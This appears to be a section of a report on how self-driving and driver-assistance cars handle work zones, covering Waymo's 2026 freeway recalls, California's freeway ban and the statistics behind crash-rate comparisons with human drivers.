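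The solution is harder to apply on ordinary roads. The Virginia team pointed out that another company's driving system might not respond to the vest's message even if it could receive it. The staged work zone had only two or three people in it, all wearing vests. An official from Minnesota's transportation department noted that a real site may have hundreds of workers in one day, some for only five minutes. U.S. DOT also records the team's view that the project did not represent what public traffic would require, because the road was closed.

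### Drivers supervising Tesla's Autopilot

Drivers already use driver-assistance systems in ordinary work zones every day, while remaining responsible for watching the road. In *Tesla Autopilot Through Constructions* (2024), Biondi, Sahoo and Jajo had participants drive a Tesla before, inside and after a construction zone, both manually and with Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed. They measured the participants' mental workload and recorded where they looked.

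Workload did not differ between Autopilot and manual driving, or between the three sections of road. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road and towards the car's touchscreen more often as they approached the construction zone and while they were inside it. Biondi and colleagues consider this dangerous because drivers did not spend more time watching the road when they entered the zone. Some of those glances may have been to supervise the car, since Tesla's screen displays objects that the car has detected, but a driver looking at the screen can still miss a worker stepping into the lane.

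The abstracts of this version and of the journal article, *The distraction potential of driving a partially automated vehicle* (2025), don't report how often drivers took over. Such a count would be hard to interpret anyway. If a driver takes over early out of caution, nobody learns whether the car would have avoided the cones. Few takeovers may mean that the car drove well or that the driver wasn't paying attention, and the study's results make inattention harder to dismiss as an explanation.

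Drivers also choose where to switch the system on. A driverless car in the same lane must find a way through, stop safely or request remote help. A smooth supervised drive therefore shows how the person and the car perform together, but it is weak evidence of how often the car would fail alone.

### Thirty-eight drives on YouTube

*User Experience of Navigating Work Zones with Automated Vehicles* (2025), by researchers at North Dakota State University, reviews 38 cases that users filmed in work zones not arranged by researchers and posted between 2018 and 2024. Thirty involve Tesla's supervised systems and eight involve Waymo.

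The researchers searched YouTube with a program and watched every video it found. They left out videos released by the companies and videos without narration or captions. They then used an OpenAI language model to group the remaining material into 117 strengths and 105 challenges in six categories.

To check the model, the researchers classified all 222 events by hand and agreed with the model's category in 197 cases (89%). This check doesn't show whether the model missed events, or whether two people would agree on what counts as a strength. In one 2024 drive, a Tesla entered the wrong lanes and corrected itself without the driver's help, which could reasonably count as a strength or a weakness.

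The review gives each company's results as percentages. The table converts them into numbers of events.

| Category | Tesla strengths | Tesla challenges | Waymo strengths | Waymo challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and sensing | 27 | 28 | 3 | 2 |
| Decisions and planning | 32 | 13 | 6 | 2 |
| Control and speed | 25 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Following signs, signals and temporary layouts | 13 | 19 | 1 | 6 |
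| Dealing with people, and human intervention | 5 | 17 | 2 | 4 |
| Weather | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 102 | 89 | 15 | 16 |

The review found that perception problems made up 31% of Tesla's challenges and 13% of Waymo's. It suggests that Waymo benefits from having lidar and radar as well as cameras. Temporary layouts and signals made up 38% of Waymo's challenges and 21% of Tesla's, a difference the review links to Waymo's reliance on maps.

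The second difference nearly disappears when the events are counted per case. Tesla had 19 of these challenges in 30 cases, or 0.63 per case, and Waymo had six in eight, or 0.75 per case. They made up a smaller share of Tesla's events largely because Tesla also had many perception problems. The difference in perception problems is still large per case, at 0.93 for Tesla and 0.25 for Waymo, although Waymo's figure comes from just two events. The videos also ranged from less than a minute to over 20 minutes, so the amount of driving varied from case to case.

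The reactions of the people filming also differed, with 77% positive in the Tesla cases and 38% in the Waymo cases, though the Waymo figure is based on only three of eight cases. The review gives an overall figure of 74% positive, but its own breakdown adds up to 26 of 38 cases, or 68%.

Individual cases are more informative than the totals. In San Francisco in 2023, a Waymo car waited for a worker's stop sign, moved off when the sign changed to "slow", and later changed its route to avoid utility work. Another Waymo car stopped near the edge of an open trench and reversed away only after a worker placed cones in front of it. In Chandler in 2024, workers moved cones to clear a path and waved a car through, but the car did not move. One Tesla case is close to a paired test because version 12 of the software found another route around a fenced closure where version 11 had failed.

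Researchers also use such videos because companies rarely describe failures in detail. The supplement to *ROADWork* (2025) takes its examples from customers' posts. In one example, a commercial self-driving car missed a left-detour sign, and in another, a car did not change its planned path in response to an arrow board.

### Why posted videos cannot give a failure rate

The near-even split between strengths and challenges in the 38 cases is compatible with very different failure rates, because nobody knows how many drives went unfilmed or how people decided what to post. For example, if a car fails in 1% of 10,000 passes through work zones, and people post half of the 100 failures and one in 200 of the successes, about 50 videos of each kind will appear. A car that fails in 10% of its passes could produce almost the same mixture if people posted only one in 20 of its failures and the same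 share of successes as before.

The bias may also differ between the companies. A Tesla owner testing new software may film a whole drive and describe everything that goes well, while a bystander is more likely to start filming after a driverless taxi has got stuck. Requiring narration or captions also favours people who thought the drive was worth explaining.

### What permits and approvals ask

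Some of these trials had to meet conditions that concerned the safety of the trial rather than the ability of the car. For the Virginia demonstration, the team applied to the express lanes' operator like any other contractor, describing its activities, protective equipment, risks and precautions. Penn State does not let its researchers use products that are not yet on the market in live road tests, which ruled out the Virginia vest.

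Austin has no authority under Texas law to regulate driverless cars, so it depends on operators to cooperate. It tells them about active work zones and asks them to avoid certain areas. After two incidents at the same place, officials inspect the site with the operator. The city may then put up a sign, or the operator may agree to keep its cars away.

Regulators can demand more when they approve vehicles. The draft United Nations rules required manufacturers to describe the operational design domain, which gives a regulator specific claims to check but doesn't prove them. To check a claim about work zones, an examiner would have to set out layouts that the developer had not practised and, if the claim covered rain, repeat them on a wet road. Pennsylvania's 19 layouts would be a reasonable starting point, but the examiner would also need to move some of the cones because a developer could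 train on all 19.

### Too few runs and too little surprise

In 2022, 891 people died in US work zones. Sahu and colleagues cite federal figures of about one work-zone death for every 4 billion vehicle-miles travelled. A trial of a few hundred runs cannot measure anything that rare, but it can measure how often a car hits a cone, enters a closed lane or stops needlessly, provided the team publishes the number of attempts as well as failures. Even 304 runs without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 1%. At that rate, a taxi passing ten work zones a day would fail about once every ten days.

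Drivers can anticipate a test layout when they repeat it. In *Effects of Work Zone Infrastructure on Transitioning From Automated to Manual Driving*, a closed-track study of drivers taking back control from an assistance system, Sanchez, Weaver and colleagues had participants drive twice through a work zone with a lane reduction, so on the second pass they knew the lane would end. Test plans can also leave out the removal of a work zone. In Austin, one driverless car was involved in a collision after trying to avoid a lane that had already reopened.

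Trials often avoid bad weather as well. When the Virginia researchers tested an automated truck that carries a crash cushion behind road crews, they worked between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. and avoided heavy rain and fog. This matters because, according to *Autonomous Vehicles*, snow covering the lane markings interfered with a University of Minnesota car's navigation in experiments.

California's transportation department, Caltrans, plans to study safety at active freeway work zones and lane closures, which are less artificial than a staged site. The study will compare safety before and after vehicles can receive standardized work-zone data. It will cover human drivers as well as automated ones, which would provide the human comparison missing from Pennsylvania's combinations. Crews may also change how they set out their sites between the two periods, which could make it harder to isolate the effect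 of the data.

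## Incidents, recalls and permit restrictions in driverless services

Driverless taxis encounter work zones in ordinary service, with no safety driver to take over. In the United States, their failures can leave two kinds of public record. A company that finds a safety defect in its equipment must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator. In California, driverless companies also need permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can restrict or suspend those permits. Recall reports are more systematic than posted videos, but companies write the reports and can include only the events they have noticed.

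In 2026, Waymo recalled its software over its behaviour on freeways, changed the software, resumed freeway driving and then had to file a second recall for much the same behaviour.

### Thirteen cars in closed lanes

The first six events happened in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19, according to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The cars drove past signs marking a freeway ramp as closed and entered planned construction zones. On April 20 a Waymo safety committee began reviewing the events. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars detect and respond to closures.

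On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove through gaps in a row of cones into closed freeway lanes where crews were working. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger, Elliot Slade, who said the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". Waymo's committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, describes a San Francisco couple's ride that month in a car that sped through a construction zone while police chased it.

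According to Waymo, the driving system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The filing doesn't break the seven cars down by cause, although the two causes call for different repairs. Better cone detection would help a car that missed the closure, but not one that detected the cones and still treated the gap between them as safer than, say, a tight merge beside a truck. PlanT 2.0 had a similar problem in the Fail2Drive tests, where it received the exact position of every object and still drove into altered construction sites.

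The Phoenix closures should have been easier to avoid, because a route planner with a current list of planned closures would not have sent a car up those ramps, even if the car could not read the signs.

### The June recall and the return to freeways

Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on June 8, and the company filed it on June 17. The recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems, which CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* identifies as those in Waymo's Jaguar cars. Waymo estimated in the filing that 100% of them had the defect, because all the cars had the same software fault. The figure doesn't measure how often a car would enter a closed lane. Waymo owns the whole fleet and updated it itself, so no car had to go to a workshop.

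The first version of the report, which NHTSA received in June, describes the remedy only in general terms. The amended version of July 2 lists the changes:

- The software recognises freeway construction zones better and gives them more priority over other hazards.
- The car slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, and responds better to emergency vehicles there.
- Waymo identifies planned construction zones better and can give a car more remote assistance if it enters one.

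Waymo began installing the software on June 16, started returning to freeways on June 25 and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

Each change could have side effects that would not show up in a count of closed-lane entries. A car that gives cones more priority may stay in its lane when another vehicle merges too close. A car that slows whenever it detects a possible construction zone will sometimes slow on an open freeway, with fast traffic behind it. Retraining made SimLingo more cautious in this way in the simulator. It handled blocked roads better but harmless construction sites worse.

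### Eleven more entries

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's next filing on the subject, numbered 26E086, lists eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the passage Wilkins quotes. The filing lists three more incidents on November 9, when three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction.

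These are almost certainly the three cars that the DMV reported on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates that incident to November 5, which would put it before the update and make it useless as evidence about the update's effects. The later date is more likely because it matches the filing, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on Tuesday, November 17, also places the incident in the previous week.

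The day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, a manoeuvre in which police hold back the traffic behind them. Rivers reports that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it. The lanes were open and correctly marked, and only the behaviour of the traffic had changed.

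### California's restriction and the November recalls

On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the order restricts both the company's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. He told KQED that the latest incidents happened after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed May 18.

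Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Rides on city streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes and covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. On November 30 the company was still working on a permanent remedy, and the cars stay off freeways until it has one. The other recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic by hand.

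Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo attributes its cars' entries into closed lanes to unusual circumstances. The company says the entries caused no collisions or injuries and that its cars have a lower overall rate of injury crashes than human drivers. It has also called the entries "largely isolated incidents". Eleven entries in 40 days is about one every three or four days, which is frequent for a fleet but could still be a tiny share of the closures its cars passed.

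The lack of collisions doesn't establish that the entries were low-risk. If each entry had an independent 24% chance of a collision, all eleven would still avoid one about 5% of the time. The three cars at Burlingame entered the same site, so the eleven entries are not fully independent.

Three people died in March 2025 when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China. The car had been travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance switched on. Roadworks had closed its side of the expressway and diverted traffic to the other. By Xiaomi's published timeline, the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow, the driver took over about a second later, and the car hit the barrier two to four seconds after the warning. At 116 km/h, a car covers 64 metres in two seconds and 129 metres in four, and it needs 74 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared.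 Instant braking could therefore have stopped the car in time if the warning came four seconds before the impact, but not if it came two seconds before.

The DMV therefore had a case for acting without knowing how often the cars fail. A car that enters a lane at freeway speed while people are working there could kill someone, and Waymo had already tried once to prevent this. The remaining question is whether the June remedy helped at all.

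### Recurrence as a test of the remedy

The two freeway recalls allow a crude before-and-after comparison because Waymo installed its remedy between the periods they cover. The company's filings record 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 through May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 through November 9.

The recurrence proves that the remedy did not eliminate the behaviour. It also shows that whatever testing Waymo did before June 25 failed to expose the remaining problem, or led the company to underestimate it. The similar totals do not show that the remedy was useless. To measure its effect, we would need Z, the number of freeway work zones that the cars passed in each period:

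relative change in entry rate = (11 / Z_autumn) / (13 / Z_spring) − 1

Suppose the cars passed 10,000 work zones in the spring period. This figure and the autumn ones below are invented.

| Work zones passed in autumn | Entries per 1,000, spring | Entries per 1,000, autumn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.3 | 2.2 | +69% |
| 10,000 | 1.3 | 1.1 | −15% |
| 20,000 | 1.3 | 0.55 | −58% |

The remedy would appear to have lowered the entry rate only if the cars passed at least 85% as many work zones in the autumn as in the spring. They probably did, because Waymo's driverless fleet grew from 3,791 systems in April to 4,488 in November, according to its recalls, and the company restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period. If the number of work zones passed grew in line with the fleet, the entry rate fell by nearly 30%.

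That estimate is very uncertain. If the entries were independent events, the counts would be compatible with anything from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of about 60%. The true uncertainty is larger because the entries came in groups. All the cars share software, so one row of cones can cause problems for seven of them in a day, and a remedy that fixed only that layout would look very effective.

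The recalls also differ in scope, as the June one covers construction zones and fifth-generation systems, while the November one covers closed lanes and two generations of systems. By the autumn, Waymo had also become better at identifying cars that might enter planned construction zones, so it may have recorded entries that it would have missed in the spring.

The published counts begin on October 1, more than three months after the cars started to return to freeways. If the cars made no entries in July, August or September, something probably changed in the autumn, such as the software, the roads the cars used or the amount of construction. At a constant rate, all eleven entries would be very unlikely to fall in the last 40 of the 138 days. If the counts leave out summer entries, the remedy did worse than the comparison suggests.

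The November 6 update is even harder to judge. Three cars entered closed lanes three days later, so the update did not prevent this kind of entry. But all three did so at a single site, which is not enough to estimate a rate.

Waymo could answer much of this with data that its cars probably already collect. It could publish how many freeway work zones the cars passed and how many they entered, by software version. If the updated cars passed 3,000 work zones without entering one, and the sites were varied enough to count as independent, their true entry rate would very likely be below one in 1,000. Waymo could also replay the April and May scenes in simulation with the old and new software, much as Fail2Drive compares paired routes. That would isolate the effect of the software, though only on layouts the engineers had already studied.

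### Stopping correctly, then moving too soon

Waymo's school-bus recall also raises the question of whether the remedy worked. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo finished deploying new software on November 17, 2025.

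On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether that remedy had worked. The agency found that most of the reported incidents came after the remedy date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

This is strong evidence that the remedy was incomplete, but "most" is a weak measure of its effect because almost a year had passed since the update. If there were 10 violations in the three months before a remedy and 15 in the twelve months after it, 60% would have come after the remedy even though the monthly rate fell from 3.3 to 1.25. Changes in fleet size, the number of school days and reporting effort would also affect the comparison.

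The November recall for manual traffic control involves a similar mistake. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo completed a software update for the problem on November 6, before filing the recall.

In both cases, a test that recorded only whether the car stopped would have passed it. The car also has to keep the reason for the stop in memory and stay stopped until the bus or the officer releases it. This matters in work zones as well, where a passing truck can hide a worker's sign for several seconds. A useful test would hide the sign partway through the stop and continue until the worker turned it to "slow".

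On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival. The taxi hit her too and stopped, but it did the worst damage when it moved again. Its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi tried to pull over, as it was designed to do, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally sensible after a collision, but here the safe action was to stay put. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because it judged that the company had misrepresented safety information, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars.

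### A flood the car detected

On April 20, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that on faster roads the cars may slow but not stop for such water, which can cause a loss of control. The recall covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation systems.

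The failure lay in the decision, since the car had already detected the hazard. It was uncertain about the hazard, though, because a camera sees the surface of the water and not its depth, and a car that stopped for every puddle would be unusable in rain. The right threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. If driving into deep water does 200 times as much harm as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds

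1 / 200 = 0.5%

Unnecessary stops are more dangerous on faster roads, because the traffic behind may not expect them. That might explain why the defect concerned faster roads, though the filing doesn't include a reason.

Slowing down is a good response to many uncertain hazards, because a slower car does less damage and has more time to react. But driving slowly does not make deep water safe to enter. Slowing would have helped only if the car had used the extra time to estimate the depth and then stopped.

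On the day of the incident, Waymo changed where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This was an interim remedy, and in a letter about the recall NHTSA required an amended report describing the final remedy.

### The price of keeping cars away

The flood restrictions and the freeway ban both narrow the operational design domain. They take effect quickly and don't require the company to understand exactly why the car failed, but they can greatly inconvenience passengers. A 15-mile journey takes 15 minutes at 60 mph on a freeway and 36 minutes at an average of 25 mph on city streets, even if the street route is just as short. A flood restriction can remove the service when walking or waiting for a bus is least pleasant.

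These restrictions don't always improve safety overall, because a car that may not use the freeway has to drive somewhere else:

change in expected harm = (added street miles × harm per street mile) − (removed freeway miles × harm per freeway mile)

A freeway ban could raise or lower total harm, because city streets have more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, but freeway crashes happen at higher speeds. The ban does protect freeway workers, who gain nothing from the rides and did not choose to share a lane with the cars.

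A regulator can also limit the number of cars rather than where they drive. In August 2023, after one of Cruise's taxis collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. Halving the fleet should roughly halve the number of incidents, but it leaves the risk per mile unchanged.

Under California's Assembly Bill 1777, whose requirements for driverless cars apply from July 2026, emergency officials can send a company a message marking out an area. The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. This would help at a fire or a flooded underpass, where a car might not recognise the danger until it was too close.

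A car at 30 mph can still travel a mile in two minutes, so some cars could enter the area before they received the instruction. Those already inside would have to find a way out, possibly through blocked streets. The rule also does little for a rolling traffic break, because the closed area moves with the police vehicles. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, requests for remote help delayed Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights. In a similar citywide event, officials could keep more cars from entering the worst areas, but a stranded car might still need help to leave.

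| Restriction | What it avoids | What it can miss | Cost to navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned closures marked in the route planner | Known closed ramps and roads | Unreported work and cones that crews have moved | Usually a short detour |
| No driving at times and places with a high flood risk | Most predictable floods on faster roads | Sudden floods and burst water mains | No service, or long detours, during storms |
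| No freeways | Every freeway closure and traffic break | Closures on city streets | Longer trips every day |
| Emergency no-entry areas | Incidents that officials have reported | The first minutes, and incidents that move | Blocked destinations until officials reopen the area |

The broadest restriction in the table most reliably prevents freeway incursions, but it also inconveniences passengers the most. To avoid only the closed stretches of freeway, Waymo would have to learn reliably of every closure before its cars arrived, but on November 9 three of its cars entered a closure even though the company had been working on the problem since April.

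Getting a restriction lifted is also difficult because the restriction limits how a company can gather the evidence it needs. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways, and it has given no timeline. Waymo can no longer gather that evidence by carrying passengers on freeways without a driver. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes how the company normally expands, through closed-course trials and then phased testing on public roads. Waymo's specialists can still supervise freeway drives, but when one takes over near a row of cones, the company will have to work out afterwards, probably in simulation, whether the car would have driven through them. It will also have to report the result alongside the number of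 work zones the cars passed.

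## Crash rates and disengagement reports

Waymo answered the November recalls partly by pointing to its overall crash record, which is strong. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The rates are 0.67 and 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a difference of about 841 crashes:

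(3.77 − 0.67) × 271.3 = 841

Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% rarer, and crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% rarer. The counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

The comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo still has too few freeway miles. It therefore leaves out freeways, where the company's cars entered closed lanes.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

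The method follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper on Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles.

1. Waymo takes police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven from the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets.
2. It counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. When two human drivers collide, the mileage total includes both cars, so the crash total must include both too.
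3. It raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

If police reports contain 68% of injury crashes, the benchmark without the third step's correction would be 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82% after the correction. The airbag comparison has no such correction and also shows an 82% reduction.

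The fourth step can greatly change the measured reduction in crashes. Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their city-wide average is 2.8. A fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should instead be compared with a benchmark of 5.2. If that fleet has one injury crash per million miles, its rate is 64% below the city-wide average and 81% below the adjusted benchmark.

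Waymo does not adjust the benchmark for weather or time of day. The human mileage figures are annual averages, so they don't show how much people drive in the rain or at 2 a.m.

### What independent researchers accept

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, reached a similar result with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents and kept those that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police, rather than correcting for crashes that human drivers fail to report. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

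The table compares the two sets of injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Waymo's comparison: Waymo / human | Reduction | IIHS comparison: Waymo / human | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 0.67 / 3.77 | 82% | 0.28 / 1.49 | 81% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 / 1.95 | 71% | 0.25 / 1.33 | 81% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 / 6.71 | 90% | 0.31 / 1.27 | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 / 2.49 | 65% | 0.39 / 1.73 | 77% |

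The overall reductions are similar in both comparisons even though the underlying rates differ by a factor of more than two, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one way of counting. The figures for individual cities are much less reliable. San Francisco shows the largest reduction in Waymo's comparison and the smallest in the one by Teoh and colleagues. Most of that disagreement comes from the rates for human drivers, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive.

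IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues add that the result may not hold in new cities or for other companies. No other operator publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues also point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a fleet that crashes less often than that average isn't necessarily safe.

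Driverless cars also often travel empty, which complicates the comparison. Of the 64 crashes, 31 involved a Waymo car with nobody inside. Six of those caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people on board. If the empty cars had carried passengers and their crashes had caused injuries at the same rate as those of occupied cars, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21, and the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 81% to about 74%. Putting fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it isn't evidence of how well the software drives. Waymo replies that its airbag figures, which don't depend on whether anyone is in its car, show a similar reduction.

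*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crash that occur rather than their frequency, so it doesn't need mileage data. The study covers 2,450 federal crash reports from all operators and compares the 828 from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported crashes of human drivers. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times they were hit from behind, whereas human drivers did both equally often.

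A low share of single-vehicle crashes matters for changed roads, because a car that hits a barrier or leaves a flooded road will often crash alone. But the companies write the crash reports themselves, and their wording can affect the analysis. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but a language model given only the written descriptions identified seven of them. Jang therefore used the contact data for the rear-end result.

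### How an average hides rare conditions

A fleet can do badly in an uncommon situation without much effect on its overall rate. Suppose a car has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles on ordinary streets but 7.54 in work zones, twice the human average, and drives 1% of its miles there. Its overall rate is

0.99 × 0.67 + 0.01 × 7.54 = 0.74

The reduction compared with human drivers would fall only from 82% to 80%.

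The average can also hide changes over time. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring fleets that move into new conditions, cites a Waymo total of 170.7 million miles through December 2025. More than a third of the miles in the latest comparison therefore come from the first half of 2026. Waymo combines data from all its software versions to have enough to analyze, so it would be hard to detect a version that was worse than earlier ones at driving past traffic cones.

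Withdrawing cars from difficult conditions lowers the crash rate too. Suppose human drivers have 8 injury crashes per million miles in rain and 3.3 in dry weather, and do 10% of their driving in rain. Their average is 3.77. A self-driving system that drove equally well but parked whenever it rained would have a rate of 3.3 and appear 12% safer. Matching by location doesn't remove this advantage, because the human figures for each street include rainy days. The effect is far too small to explain an 82% reduction, but restrictions such as those Waymo introduced for floods can improve the record without improving the driving.

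A car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything, or passes a worker with half a metre to spare, adds distance but no crash. If that distance counted towards the comparison at all, it would very slightly lower the crash rate. Waymo's crash record and the DMV's freeway ban are therefore compatible.

### What a record of zero can show

When a fleet has had no crashes of some kind, the number of miles determines how much that means. If crashes occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

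e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, and presents this as a 100% reduction in both cities. Its cars had driven 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, so the upper bound on their rate of such crashes is 3 / 67.1 = 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta they had driven 8.6 million miles, and the upper bound is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta record therefore doesn't rule out that Waymo's cars have a higher rate of these crashes than human drivers.

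The same calculation shows what we could conclude about work zones from Waymo's mileage. Waymo doesn't publish the share of its driving that takes place in them, so the shares below are assumptions. The calculation also assumes no injury crashes.

| Assumed share of miles in work zones | Work-zone miles | Upper bound, injury crashes per million miles | Compared with the human average of 3.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
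| 0.1% | 0.27 million | 11.1 | 2.9 times as high |
| 1% | 2.7 million | 1.1 | 71% lower |
| 5% | 13.6 million | 0.22 | 94% lower |

If 1% of Waymo's miles were in work zones, its average crash rate would imply about two injury crashes there, rather than zero. Two crashes would raise the upper bound to 6.3 / n, or 2.3 per million miles, still 38% below the human average. That average covers all surface streets, and the human rate in work zones may be higher. Waymo has probably driven enough to support a useful comparison of injury crashes, if it published its work-zone miles and crashes and someone measured the human rate there.

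The federal work-zone death rate that Sahu and colleagues cite divides work-zone deaths by all miles driven in the United States, not just those in work zones. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, when 891 people died in work zones. If 1% of those miles were in work zones, the rate there was one death per 36 million miles. Waymo's assumed 2.7 million work-zone miles, with no deaths, would give an upper bound on its death rate of one per 0.9 million miles, 40 times the human rate.

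The assumed share cancels out of this comparison as long as it is the same for Waymo and for human drivers:

(3 / 271.3 million) ÷ (891 / 3.2 trillion) ≈ 40

Waymo would need about 10.8 billion miles in total, with no work-zone deaths, to bring the bound down to the human rate. At its early 2026 pace of about 100 million miles in six months, that would take more than 50 years, though the fleet is growing. The human figure has changed little. Roads & Bridges' *Work Zone Crashes, Safety Efforts in Focus* gives 850 deaths for 2024.

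### Crashes in rain and darkness

Teoh and colleagues also sorted crashes by road surface and lighting. Two of Waymo's 64 crashes (3.1%) happened on wet roads, compared with 4.9% of human drivers' crashes. In the dark, the shares were 41% and 27%. The researchers warn that these figures don't show how likely a crash is in each condition, because nobody has published the mileage. What the missing mileage could change is easy to work out:

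wet-road rate, Waymo ÷ human = 0.32 × (3.1 / 4.9) × (human share of miles on wet roads / Waymo's share)

The first number is Waymo's overall crash rate divided by the human rate, and the first two terms multiply to 0.20. If Waymo's cars did the same share of their driving on wet roads as human drivers did, their crash rate on wet roads was 80% lower. If their share was only a fifth of the human share, the wet-road crash rates were equal. Two crashes are also too few for a reliable estimate.

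The evidence on night driving is better because Waymo has obtained hourly counts of human traffic. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, describes a study that compares 127 million Waymo miles with human driving at the same places, days and times. Waymo had 359 fewer injury crashes than expected from this benchmark, and the hours between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. accounted for 189 (53%) of that difference. Waymo's injury crash rate was lower than the human rate in every period studied.

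Human drivers do only about 1.5% of their miles overnight, and Waymo's fleet does about four times that share. If human drivers crash four times as often in those hours as on average, a benchmark with Waymo's mix of hours would be about 14% higher. Ignoring the time of day therefore probably makes Waymo look slightly worse in its headline comparison. The overnight driving also helps explain why so many of Waymo's crashes happen in the dark.

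Older studies of weather have the same problem with mileage. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) found that the odds that a crash happened in rain were about a third as high for automated cars as for human drivers. The odds that it happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high. They suggest that radar helps in rain and that cameras adapt slowly to changing light. But companies would get the first result without any benefit from radar if they kept their cars off the road in rain, and more testing at dawn and dusk could contribute to the second.

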